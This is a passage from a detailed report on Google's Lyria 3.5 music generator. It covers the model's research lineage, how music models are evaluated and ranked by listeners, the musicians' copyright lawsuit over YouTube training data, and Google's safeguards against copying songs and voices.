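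MusicLM could also take a hummed or whistled tune and perform it in the style described by a text prompt, which developers can't do with Lyria 3.5 through the API. But it inherited two weaknesses from MuLan: it mishandled negations, so a request for "no drums" could fail, and it did not reliably follow the order of events in a prompt. Lyria 3.5's section tags and timestamps depend on following that order, so Google must have found a better way to pass the text to the model.

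Five of MusicLM's 13 authors appear in Google DeepMind's credits for Lyria 3, two of them among its main developers. This overlap doesn't show that the two models share a design.

### Learning from listeners' choices

A model can predict noise or tokens accurately and still make dull music, because the training loss measures only how well it reproduces patterns in recordings. In *MusicRL*, Cideron and colleagues (2024) tried to train MusicLM to make music people prefer, using reinforcement learning with a program that scored the pieces.

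In the researchers' first version, the scores measured how well a piece matched its prompt and how clean it sounded. Evaluators who had a preference chose this version over the original MusicLM 83% of the time. For the second version, the researchers collected choices that MusicLM users had made between pairs of pieces, trained a network called a reward model to predict such choices, and used its scores instead. Evaluators preferred this version to the original 74% of the time. A third version combined both kinds of score, and evaluators preferred it to each alternative more than 62% of the time.

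Developers usually fit a reward model with a simple rule. The network gives piece A a score $r_A$ and piece B a score $r_B$, and the predicted chance that a listener prefers A is:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $e$ is a constant of about 2.72. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the listeners' actual choices as closely as possible. Nobody has to define good music in advance.

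This matters because text match and audio quality account for only some of listeners' preferences. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of the field, attributes this finding to the MusicRL experiments.

MusicRL is the closest published precedent for the human feedback mentioned in Lyria 3's model card. But MusicRL used a model that generates tokens, and Google has not explained how it adapted the idea to Lyria 3, which uses latent diffusion. Google also has not said whether the feedback came from users, paid raters or musicians.

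### Token models and a disputed comparison

Google kept developing token models for live music. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Lyria RealTime, the model behind MusicFX DJ, and Magenta RealTime, a smaller related model that anyone can download and inspect. The paper gives far more technical detail than Google has released about Lyria 3 or 3.5.

Magenta RealTime divides each second of sound into 25 frames and describes each frame with 16 tokens, so it generates 400 tokens a second. The first token in a frame gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. The model works in two-second chunks. For each chunk, it receives a simplified version of the previous ten seconds and an embedding of the requested style from MusicCoCa, a model that builds on MuLan. Players can mix styles by averaging embeddings. For example,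 averaging "techno" and "flute" gives roughly the same result as "techno flute".

The table compares this with the 2024 Stable Audio model for a three-minute piece.

| | Magenta RealTime | Stable Audio (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Predicts tokens in order | Removes noise from the whole latent |
| Amount to generate | 72,000 tokens in 90 chunks | 3,870 frames, refined over 100 steps |
| Music it can take into account | The previous 10 seconds | The whole piece |
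| Earliest playback | After the first chunk | After the last step |
| Changes to earlier parts | Not possible | Possible until the last step |

Tokens suit a performer who wants the music to react within a few seconds. They work less well for a song with a returning chorus, at least with such a short memory. The Lyria Team acknowledged that ten seconds of memory is enough for melodies and chord progressions, but not for longer song structures. *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a live diffusion system, adds that Lyria RealTime cannot revise tokens it has already committed to.

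The distinction has come up in court. A group of independent musicians suing Google over Lyria 3 argues, among other things, that Google extracted "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a singer. Google's lawyers wrote in their motion to dismiss (2026) that an open-source model "sharing Lyria's architecture" contains no trace of voiceprints. They later identified the model as Magenta RealTime. They presented the remark as an allegation in the musicians' complaint, but Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' lawsuit over Lyria 3 AI training* reported the shared architecture as fact.

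Google's technical documents support the comparison only for Lyria RealTime. The Lyria Team wrote that Lyria RealTime has the same general architecture as Magenta RealTime. Lyria 3, the model in the lawsuit, uses latent diffusion, according to its model card. The musicians' complaint, as Google's lawyers summarise it, describes training a model to predict tokens the way a language model does, which fits MusicLM and Magenta RealTime better than Lyria 3.

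Lyria 3 and Magenta RealTime could overlap in ways that Google has not disclosed. Some recent systems predict tokens first and refine them with diffusion, as Evans and colleagues noted in 2026, and Lyria 3 might use tokens in its planning step. Magenta RealTime would still be a poor test of the voiceprint claim, because Google trained it mainly on instrumental music. A lack of recognisable singers in that model is weak evidence about a model built to sing.

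## How good is the music, and how would anyone know?

Google calls Lyria 3.5 its "best-sounding" music model but has published no test results for it. The best independent evidence comes from blind listening tests, in which people compare songs without knowing which model made them. Lyria 3.5 ranks fifth of 13 models on *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a leaderboard for songs with singing from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It is well behind Suno's newest model and about level with Google's Lyria 3 Pro.

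### What Google claims

In July, Google claimed improvements in melody, lyrics, singing and pronunciation. It also released a sample track with a female pop voice, Music Business Worldwide reported. In September, Google also claimed richer arrangements and cleaner, more detailed sound. A track that a company picks itself can show how good a model's best output is, but not how often the model produces music that good.

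For Lyria 3, Google DeepMind at least outlined its testing in the model card. Music experts helped design an evaluation spanning many genres, moods and instruments, including some outside the range of the training data. The tests covered musical quality, singing, audio fidelity and how well each track followed its prompt. Google reported only that Lyria 3 had much better audio fidelity than Lyria 2 and followed prompts more accurately in songs with lyrics. It gave no figures for either result, and no results for musical quality or singing.

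The card predates Lyria 3.5, and Google's developer page for the new model lists technical specifications but no evaluation.

Google may use more than numbers to judge its models. In *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of the podcast Google AI: Release Notes, members of the Lyria team discussed taste, expertise and the importance of "vibe" when people evaluate music.

### Comparing generated music with recordings

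A common automatic measure is the Fréchet audio distance, or FAD. Researchers collect a set of generated clips and a set of real recordings. A neural network turns each clip into an embedding, and a formula measures how far apart the two sets are. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would be:

$$\text{FAD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), $r$ stands for the real recordings and $g$ for the generated clips. Suppose the number describes how bright a clip sounds. If the real recordings average 5 with a spread of 2, and the generated clips average 6 with a spread of 1, the FAD is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FAD is better. Actual embeddings contain many numbers, so the full formula also compares how those numbers vary together.

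FAD can detect noisy audio and show whether a model's output as a whole resembles real music. But it doesn't measure whether the music matches the prompts, so a model that answered every request for folk with a random mix of good pop, jazz and techno could still score well.

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) is also a poor guide to what people like. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed it to evaluate software that cleans up music recordings, and found a correlation of 0.52 with human judgements of distorted audio, where 1 is a perfect match. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, gave it a harder test by moving some notes in MIDI music to the wrong time or pitch and turning the result into clean audio. FAD scores did not reliably get worse as the number of wrong notes increased.

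Huang and colleagues also asked people to choose between tracks from different music generators. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with FAD's ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, FAD puts about 57% of pairs of generators in the same order as listeners do, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' own measure, which uses a different network and formula, reached 0.62, or about 81% of pairs.

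FAD scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) showed that the score depends on the number of clips, the choice of network and the quality of the reference recordings.

### Checking whether a track fits its prompt

To measure how well music matches a description, researchers often use CLAP, a type of model similar to MuLan. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the track and the prompt. It is close to 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

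CLAP scores match listeners' judgments fairly well for broad labels. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,500 people made 15,600 choices between ten-second clips. In half of the questions, they chose the clip that better fitted three tags for things like genre, instrument and mood. CLAP models trained on music ranked the 12 generators in much the same order as these listeners did.

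CLAP does badly on details. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) wrote captions for 400 recordings, then swapped one property between two instruments, so "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became a clean guitar and a distorted piano. Four CLAP-style models preferred the correct caption 43% to 52% of the time on average, no better than guessing. In another test, they couldn't tell which of two instruments came in first. The ferry song needs the accordion to play alone before the guitar and drums enter, so a CLAP score would not show whether Lyria followed that instruction.

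The same weakness affects an academic comparison that includes Lyria 3. *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 26,000 clips generated by 13 systems matched their prompts, which were based on 100 commercial tracks. CLAP similarity made up 40% of the score, genre 35%, and tempo and timbre the remaining 25%. Lyria 3 and Stable Audio 2.5 both scored 0.634, ahead of Lyria 2 at 0.585. Stable Audio 3 scored 0.631, too close to Lyria 3 to separate them.

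This gives some independent support to Google's claim that Lyria 3 follows prompts better than Lyria 2. But that claim was about songs with lyrics, and Adorni and colleagues removed any singing before they scored the clips. They have not yet checked their combined score against human judgements, and they did not test Lyria 3.5, Suno or ElevenLabs's music model.

### Experts, and programs that predict their ratings

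A trained listener can notice that a song has a good tune but a muddy mix, which a single similarity score can't show. Researchers sometimes ask people to rate tracks from 1 to 5, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. Asking them to choose between two anonymous tracks avoids this problem. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test with 50 people who had experience making or producing music. They preferred the new model, Qwen-Music, to Suno V5.5 in 50.3% of comparisons, effectively a tie. Panels like this are small and expensive, and Qwen-Music's own developers ran this one.

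Several teams have tried to save money by training programs to predict people's judgements. *TuneJury* (2026) presents one that picked the same track as human voters in about 72% of pairs. But these programs can give very different results. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues used two of them, SongBench and AudioBox, to score five music generators. Mureka V9 came first on all seven SongBench scales, which include melody, singing and mixing, but last on all three AudioBox scales that measure quality.

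A high score also means less when developers have used the same program to choose their songs. For one comparison, *YuE2* (2026) generated eight versions of each song and kept one, mainly by its SongBench score for musicality. The chosen songs beat Suno v6 on SongBench's overall average, 6.96 to 6.56, but expert listeners preferred Suno v6 in 59.3% of their judgements and YuE2 in 31.6%, with the rest ties. Neither team scored a Lyria model with these programs, so their results can't establish how good Lyria 3.5 is.

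### Turning votes into a ranking

Leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis's rely on blind pairwise votes. A listener hears two tracks made from the same prompt and picks one. Software then looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes, using the same kind of rule as the reward models in the previous section. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the expected chance that a listener prefers model A to model B is:

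$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. On the vocal leaderboard, Suno v6 has a rating of 1144 and Lyria 3.5 has 1051, a gap of 93 points. If Artificial Analysis uses the standard scale, the calculation for Suno v6 is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−93/400)) = 1 ÷ 1.585, or 63%. Listeners should therefore prefer Suno v6 in about 63 of every 100 pairs and Lyria 3.5 in the other 37.

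Votes measure overall preference directly, which no formula does well, but they don't show the reason for it. A voter might choose a track for its tune, its singer or its closer match to the prompt, and the vote counts the same in each case.

### Where Lyria 3.5 stands

Artificial Analysis generates one track per prompt, about three minutes long if the model allows it, and has each model write its own lyrics. It adjusts all tracks to a similar loudness so that volume doesn't affect the votes. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says that only votes from its own vetted evaluators count towards the current ratings, which use a statistical method updated in October 2026.

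The table shows selected models from the vocal leaderboard. The last column uses the formula above. "Samples" appears to mean the number of comparisons that included the model.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Samples | Expected wins for Lyria 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 3,037 | 37% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 3,151 | 39% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 3,107 | 43% |
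| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 3,097 | 48% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 3,164 | – |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 1030–1066 | 3,158 | 50% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 (ElevenLabs) | 1016 | 998–1034 | 3,220 | 55% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | fixed reference | 3,299 | 57% |

Suno's lead is too large to be due to chance. Suno released v6 within days of Lyria 3.5's arrival in Gemini, and v6-mini is its free model, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). People who don't pay for either service can therefore get songs from Suno that listeners tend to prefer.

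The comparison with Lyria 3 Pro is more awkward for Google, because the two models are only three points apart and their intervals overlap almost completely. After more than 3,000 comparisons for each model, there is no sign that listeners prefer Lyria 3.5.

Lyria 3.5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Lyria 3 Pro, on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, an older ranking based on user votes that did not yet include Suno v6. Lyria 3.5 came seventh with 1085 points from 2,208 samples, while Lyria 3 Pro came sixth with 1102 from 2,959. Lyria 2 had 1000. By the same formula, listeners would choose Lyria 3.5 over Lyria 2 about 62% of the time, but over Lyria 3 Pro only 48%. These ratings can't be compared with those in the table because they come from different voters and use a different reference point.

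None of this disproves Google's narrower claims. Lyria 3.5 could pronounce words more clearly or keep to a requested tempo more reliably without winning more votes. Evaluators also need to hear only ten seconds of each track, so they can vote before the first chorus, which makes the ranking weak evidence of whether a three-minute song is coherent. The prompts that users submit to Artificial Analysis are limited to 200 characters, much shorter than the ferry prompt, so they provide little evidence of how well a model handles detailed instructions.

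### Reviews and the purpose of the songs

Independent reviews of Lyria 3.5 are scarce. Sonilo, which sells AI-generated music and so has a commercial interest, tried the model in the Gemini app on 8 September. Its *Lyria 3.5 Review for Video Soundtracks (2026)* reports that a request for 60 seconds of instrumental music produced about 59.6 seconds. A request for a 54-second version produced about 64 seconds, and the strongest ending came after the video would have finished. The review did not judge the sound, and two tracks are a tiny sample. Still, the second track clearly missed the requested length, which Google said had become easier to control.

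A Tom's Guide reviewer was enthusiastic about the earlier Lyria 3. In *I tried Gemini's new Lyria 3 in-app AI song generator*, the reviewer turned a to-do list into a punk song and thought Lyria 3 stood out from dozens of other AI music tools.

The to-do list song fits the aim Google stated in February, which was fun and self-expression, not a masterpiece. By that standard, the best judge of a birthday song is the person whose birthday it is. A stranger in a blind test doesn't know the jokes in it and may reject a song that would have delighted that person. *Music Arena* (2025), which introduced a separate academic voting site, makes the related objection that ordinary listening studies put people in contrived situations, unlike those in which they choose to use music generators. On live voting sites, people enter their own prompts and choose between the results. The paper came out before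 Lyria 3, so it has no ratings for Lyria 3.5.

Other people judge the output as music, as the BBC did with the first Lyria in 2023. Google now invites that judgment by suggesting Lyria 3.5 for brand jingles and offering it to artists through Flow Music, since both uses depend on pleasing strangers. Blind votes are a fairer test for these uses, although they favour tracks that sound good on first hearing. A jingle may need little more than that, but artists also need songs that people want to hear again, and none of these tests measures that.

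## What music was Lyria trained on, and did Google have the right to use it?

Google has never published a list of the recordings it used to train Lyria or named their owners. It says it had the right to use all of them. A group of independent musicians disputes this in a lawsuit in Chicago, and the judge does not appear to have ruled yet on Google's request to dismiss the case.

### What Google has said

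When Lyria 3 came out in February 2026, the music magazine Billboard asked Google about the model's training data. A Google representative said the company had been mindful of copyright. When pressed, the representative said Google had trained Lyria only on music that it and YouTube had the right to use under "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law", according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself* (2026).

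It would be easy to shorten this to "Google trained Lyria only on licensed music", but that is not what the representative said. The statement covers three different grounds for using a recording:

- Terms of service are the standard conditions for using YouTube. Google writes them, and a musician who uploads a song can't negotiate them.
- Partner agreements are contracts with companies such as record labels and distributors, which deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* points out that these companies have their own deals with YouTube, unlike independent artists. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell which of them allow training.
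- Applicable law can allow copying without anyone's permission. In the United States, fair use permits some uses of copyrighted works, and the EU's text and data mining exception permits some copying for automated analysis.

Google's statement could be true whether it trained Lyria only on recordings that labels had licensed for that purpose or mostly on YouTube uploads from people who didn't know about Lyria. Google could claim a right to use even unlicensed recordings by relying on fair use.

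Google has said even less about Lyria 3.5. In its July announcement, it did not explain how it trained the model and left out the copyright assurances it gave with Lyria 3, as Music Business Worldwide noted. The Lyria 3 model card also applies to later versions, but it describes how Google filtered and captioned the audio, not where the audio came from. It is not publicly known whether Google added or removed music between the two versions.

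### The musicians' lawsuit

On 6 March 2026, ten musicians and a small company that releases one band's music sued Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The case, Kogon v. Google, is named after the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon. According to the *Complaint* (2026), the other plaintiffs include a Chicago firefighter who sings in an R&B band, a father and son who record folk rock at home, and the four members of the band Directrix. The best-known is probably Magnus Fiennes, who composes the music for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*.

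All of them except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. They want to bring the new case as a class action on behalf of other musicians in the same position, but the judge would have to approve that.

Their central claim is that Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria 3 without permission. On this view, Google infringed copyright when it made the copies, even if Lyria never produces a song that resembles theirs. They also accuse Google of:

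- removing information that identifies a recording, such as the artist's name and the track title
- breaking technical protections on other companies' platforms to obtain music
- helping Lyria's users to infringe copyright, and profiting from it
- misleading the public about artists' endorsement and the origin of the music
- extracting voiceprints and using musicians' voices and identities in breach of Illinois law

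The musicians want damages and a share of Google's profits. They are also asking the court to order the training data destroyed and, if necessary, the model's parameters deleted or modified, according to the parties' *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026). Such an order could force Google to retrain Lyria or withdraw it.

Much of the complaint concerns YouTube, which Google owns. YouTube's Content ID system checks each new video against recordings that copyright owners have supplied. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video, earn advertising money from it or track its views. The musicians say the system holds more than 50 million reference files, with details of who owns each recording. They allege that Google also used it as a source of training music.

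This gives them two arguments that they could not make against a start-up. Google already had the music on its own servers, so it did not need to take copies from someone else's. It also knew who owned many of the recordings and could have asked them for permission. That knowledge could increase the damages Google has to pay, because US law allows higher awards for wilful infringement.

But access to the recordings does not prove that Google trained on them. The musicians make the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party has reason to suspect but can't yet prove. Google would also have had little need for the Content ID files, since YouTube hosts a huge amount of music.

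The musicians contrast Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, a smaller model that Google trained on about 190,000 hours of stock music, which libraries license. Magenta RealTime is good evidence that Google can assemble a large training set from known sources and describe it publicly. The musicians also attribute Lyria 3's better singing to copyrighted recordings. That is harder to establish, because Google trained Magenta RealTime mainly on instrumental music, which could also explain the difference.

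### How much music earlier models used

On its first page, the *Complaint* accuses Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The two numbers come from Google's papers on two different models, MuLan and MusicLM, and do not describe the same set of recordings. The musicians give the correct pairs a few pages later:

| Model | Clips | Total length | Average length of a clip |
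|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan (2022) | about 44 million | about 370,000 hours | 30 seconds |
| MusicLM (2023) | 5 million | 280,000 hours | about 3 minutes 22 seconds |

The MuLan figures are consistent, since 44 million 30-second clips last about 367,000 hours. MusicLM's recordings average about the length of a whole song, and the software took random excerpts of 10 or 30 seconds from them during training. The MuLan and MusicLM totals can't simply be added together, because Google may have used some of the same recordings for both models.

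For MuLan, Google's researchers took one clip from each of about 50 million "internet music videos". They paired the clips with text from titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and with the names of 171 million playlists. This sounds very much like YouTube, although the phrase the musicians quote does not name the site. Google has also released research datasets of labels for short sections of YouTube videos.

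None of this establishes what Google used for Lyria 3 or 3.5. MuLan doesn't generate music, and MusicLM came out three years before Lyria 3. The musicians allege that Google kept its copies and reused them for each version of Lyria, and that the later training sets were even larger. They don't cite any document showing that Google reused the data, though it would be natural for a company to reuse data it had already collected and cleaned.

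### Google's licence argument

On 8 June 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. A motion to dismiss comes before the parties have gathered most of their evidence. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could support the claims. Google can therefore argue that it was allowed to train on the musicians' songs without admitting that it did.

Its main argument has three steps:

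1. Each musician accepted YouTube's terms of service.
2. The terms gave YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, a licence to use the uploaded music.
3. The licence covers training a music model.

If all three are correct, the copyright claims fail, because copyright owners can't sue someone for a use they have licensed.

#### Did the musicians accept the terms?

Google relies on the musicians' own statement that their music is commercially available on YouTube. It infers that they chose to put it there and agreed to YouTube's terms when they did.

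Music can reach YouTube in other ways, though. Directrix releases its songs through a distributor, EmuBands. Fiennes co-wrote more than 80 songs for the children's series *Freefonix*, and all its episodes are on YouTube, but the *Complaint* does not state who uploaded them. The *Complaint* lists the services that carry each plaintiff's music. It leaves out YouTube for the Atlanta producer Michael Mell, but states in a more general passage that all the plaintiffs' works are available there.

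By 29 June the musicians had filed their answer. According to MLex's legal news summary *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they do not accept that a written declaration from Google's lawyer can settle the disputed facts. These seem to include whether the musicians uploaded the works themselves, which version of the terms they accepted and whether they had authority to bind every rights owner.

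A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and each may have several owners. Suppose two people write a song and one of them records and uploads it. The uploader can license the recording, but may not be able to license the other writer's share of the composition. A fan who uploads a holiday video containing the song also accepts YouTube's terms, but has no rights in the song to license. Google would need another basis for training on the fan's copy, such as an agreement with the owner or fair use.

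In the *Joint Initial Status Report* in May, lawyers for both sides listed whether any plaintiff had uploaded music and agreed to the terms as an open factual question. Twelve days later, Google's motion treated the answer as settled. Judges normally leave disputed facts for a later stage, so this may be the weakest part of the motion. Google replies that the judge can read the terms now because the musicians repeatedly refer to them in their complaint, but reading the terms would not show whether any of the musicians accepted them.

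#### Does the licence cover Lyria?

The 2019 version of the terms grants a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to use uploaded content. Under this license, musicians can still license their songs to others, but Google owes them nothing for the license itself and can pass the permission on.

Google has a strong case that it holds this licence. The terms define affiliates as the other companies in the Alphabet group, which includes Google and YouTube. The musicians themselves describe Google as the company that provides YouTube. According to MLex, they mainly object to the purpose for which Google used the music.

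The terms expressly allow Google to reproduce uploaded content and to prepare derivative works, meaning new works based on it. Training involves copying, so "reproduce" fits. But the musicians argue that the terms allow this only "in connection with the service", and that building and selling a rival source of music has nothing to do with running YouTube.

Google quotes a broader phrase from the 2008 and 2012 terms, which refers to the "business" of YouTube and its affiliates. Both phrases probably come from the same clause, since Google omits some words just before the phrase it quotes. If so, the dispute would depend on how broadly the judge reads "business". If the word means anything an Alphabet company does to make money, it covers Lyria, but it would also let Google use an uploaded song in a phone advertisement without paying the musician, which few uploaders would expect. A judge could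 instead limit the word to activities that help run or promote a video site.

Another difficulty is that people who accepted the terms in 2008 could not have had Lyria in mind, because Google introduced it 15 years later. Google answers that the older terms also bound users to later changes. It cites two cases, from 2020 and 2022, in which judges relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, one of them about copyright. Neither case was about training a music generator.

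The musicians' own argument about YouTube's terms is weaker. They say the music there is not free for anyone to take, because YouTube forbids people to download or copy videos without permission. But that rule applies to the site's users, and Google relies on a separate licence from the uploaders.

Google accepts that its licence does not cover the voiceprint claim, because Illinois requires companies to get specific written consent before collecting biometric information. Google argues that the claim fails for other reasons, including that federal copyright law overrides it.

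#### Is there proof that Google used their songs?

Google calls the claim that it trained on the plaintiffs' works an "unsupported hypothesis." Its lawyers say the musicians base the claim only on the fact that their songs were on YouTube while Google was developing Lyria. They also say the complaint does not describe any Lyria track that copies one of the songs.

This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but only Google knows what is in the training set. The musicians can't inspect it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and data. In May, Google planned to ask the judge to postpone discovery until after the ruling on its motion, and the musicians planned to oppose the request. Google's public statement gives some support to the musicians' suspicion, because Google would have little reason to cite terms of service as a basis for training if it had used no uploads.

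### What happens if the licence argument fails

Google also objects to most of the claims on other grounds. It argues, for example, that the musicians don't specify what identifying information it removed from which recording. It relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* to contest the claim that it helped users infringe. Google reads the ruling as requiring the musicians to show that it actively encouraged the infringement.

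Google has fewer objections to the central claim, that it copied the music for training. Apart from the licence, its main objection is that Mell and the members of Directrix had not registered their copyrights before suing, as US law generally requires. Kogon, Fiennes and the other plaintiffs list registered works. If the judge rejects the licence argument or decides that it needs more evidence, their claim will probably go ahead.

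Google could then turn to fair use, which its motion does not argue and which it listed last among the six defences it announced in May. Judges deciding fair use consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They often need evidence, especially about the market. Arguing the licence first gives Google a chance to end the case before anyone has to examine its training data or measure Lyria's effect on musicians' income.

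### How Suno, Udio and the record labels dealt with training

Suno and Udio had no video platform whose terms they could rely on. The recording industry's trade body announced lawsuits by the major labels against both companies in June 2024, accusing them of training on copyrighted recordings without permission. By the end of July 2026, some of the labels had settled, as Music Business Worldwide reported:

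| Label | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Music Group | Settled in October 2025 | Suit continuing |
| Warner Music Group | Settled | Settled |
| Sony Music | Two suits continuing | Suit continuing |

The musicians in the Google case describe Udio's settlement with Universal as an agreement to dismantle Udio's system and rebuild it with only licensed recordings. They find this significant because four of the main contributors to the first Lyria left Google DeepMind to found Udio. They argue that Google should have known from Udio's troubles that its own approach was risky. But a settlement doesn't decide whether the training was legal, and Google may have had agreements that Udio lacked.

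Sony has taken the opposite course to Universal and Warner, filing a second suit against Udio on 20 July 2026 over more than 30,000 recordings. A judge had refused to let Sony expand its first suit, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

Even if Google trained Lyria only on music licensed by labels, some of the performers might have received nothing for that use. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, as Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports. The union says this broke its collective agreement with the labels.

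Google's own dealings with the labels are mostly private. YouTube started its Music AI Incubator with Universal in August 2023, and the press reported that month that the two companies were discussing licences for AI songs and artists' voices. The *Complaint* also cites two later news reports:

- In January 2024, Billboard reported that Google had trained a music model on major-label recordings before it approached the labels for permission. It cited four sources with knowledge of the negotiations.
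- In November 2024, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind and YouTube had built a music tool called Orca, discussed sharing revenue with labels, and then shelved the tool over copyright and legal concerns.

If the Billboard report is right, Google has trained on major-label music without clear permission at least once. But the report appeared two years before Lyria 3. By the time Lyria 3 came out, Google may have signed agreements with the labels, removed their recordings or decided that it did not need their consent.

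### Scraping YouTube from the outside

Several AI companies are in court for taking training data from YouTube without Google's permission. These cases depend mainly on a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Three judges let such claims proceed in 2026:

- In April, a New York judge allowed Sony to argue that Udio had illegally got around YouTube's defences against "stream ripping", or downloading from a streaming site. Udio had replied that these defences only prevent copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).
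- In the autumn, a California judge refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over millions of YouTube videos that it allegedly scraped to train video generators. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports.
- Also in the autumn, a New York judge allowed a similar case against Runway, another maker of video generators, to continue, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

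These were all early rulings, in which the judges had to assume the allegations were true. None of the judges decided that a company had broken the law.

Unlike ByteDance and Runway, Google runs YouTube, so it can reach the files without getting past the site's defences and can claim a licence from the people who uploaded them. The rulings are therefore of limited help to the musicians suing Google over music on YouTube. They are more relevant to the musicians' separate allegation that Google broke protections on other companies' platforms.

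If the court accepts Google's licence argument, Google will have a large supply of training music that its competitors must either license or defend using in court. Labels might still negotiate better terms through their own contracts. An independent musician could avoid granting the licence only by staying off YouTube, and even then other people could upload the songs.

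## Can Lyria copy existing songs or imitate singers?

The first Lyria could imitate singers, and in 2023 it did so on YouTube with the permission of nine artists. Google now tries to stop its music models from copying voices or existing songs, but it admits that its safeguards may fail and has published no figures on how often they do. The most detailed public evidence of copying is about Suno, which lost a German lawsuit in July 2026 after its models reproduced six well-known songs.

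### Recordings, songs and voices

A generated track can resemble an existing hit in several ways, and the law treats them differently:

- It may reproduce the sound of the original recording, which infringes the copyright in that recording. In the United States, this copyright does not cover a new recording that merely imitates the old one.
- It may contain the same melody or lyrics in a new performance. The copyright in the composition covers this, even if the singer, tempo and instruments are different.
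- It may have new words and music but sound like a particular singer or share that singer's style. Copyright protects neither a style nor a voice as such, but other laws can protect a recognisable voice. In 1988, for example, a US appeals court allowed Bette Midler to pursue a claim over a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her.

Voice laws differ between countries and between US states. They can also apply to a copied song if listeners recognise the singer.

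### Google's safeguards

Google removes duplicates from its data before training, according to Google DeepMind's model card. This should reduce copying. In its judgment against Suno, Munich Regional Court I (2026) cited research suggesting that models memorise works mainly because the works appear many times in the training data. But a hit also exists in live versions, remixes and covers, which share a melody but not the same audio. A program that looks only for identical recordings would keep them all, and Google does not explain what it counts as a duplicate.

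The next safeguard is a prompt filter, which, according to Google's developer guide, blocks requests for "specific artist voices or the generation of copyrighted lyrics". This is in some tension with what Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote in February, that the Gemini app treats an artist's name as "broad creative inspiration" and makes a track with a similar style or mood.

Both statements could be true. Google may accept "a ballad in the style of Sia" and reject "a ballad sung by Sia". The app and the API may also have different rules, or Google may have changed its policy since February. Google has not published the rule, so users can only find out what is allowed by trying.

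Google also rewrites prompts before they reach the model, and users can't see the rewritten version, according to PPC Land. The rewriting may replace an artist's name with a general description, though Google has not confirmed this. Hiding the rewritten prompt makes complaints harder to investigate, because a user whose track sounds like Sia can't check what instructions the model received.

A filter for names also can't catch every imitation. Google encourages users to describe the pitch and texture of a voice, and a detailed description could lead the model towards a famous singer's voice without naming the singer. Users may also supply their own lyrics, so the lyric filter has to distinguish the ferry song's chorus from that of a hit, even if a user has changed a few of the hit's words.

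Finally, Google checks finished tracks against existing content. It does not say what content it uses or how similar a track must be to count as a match. Software can match two copies of a recording fairly easily, but recognising a melody is harder when the key, tempo and singer have all changed.

Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that the approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that may violate their rights. But songwriters can report only tracks they hear, and they are unlikely to hear a birthday song that someone sends to a few relatives.

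### How researchers test for memorisation

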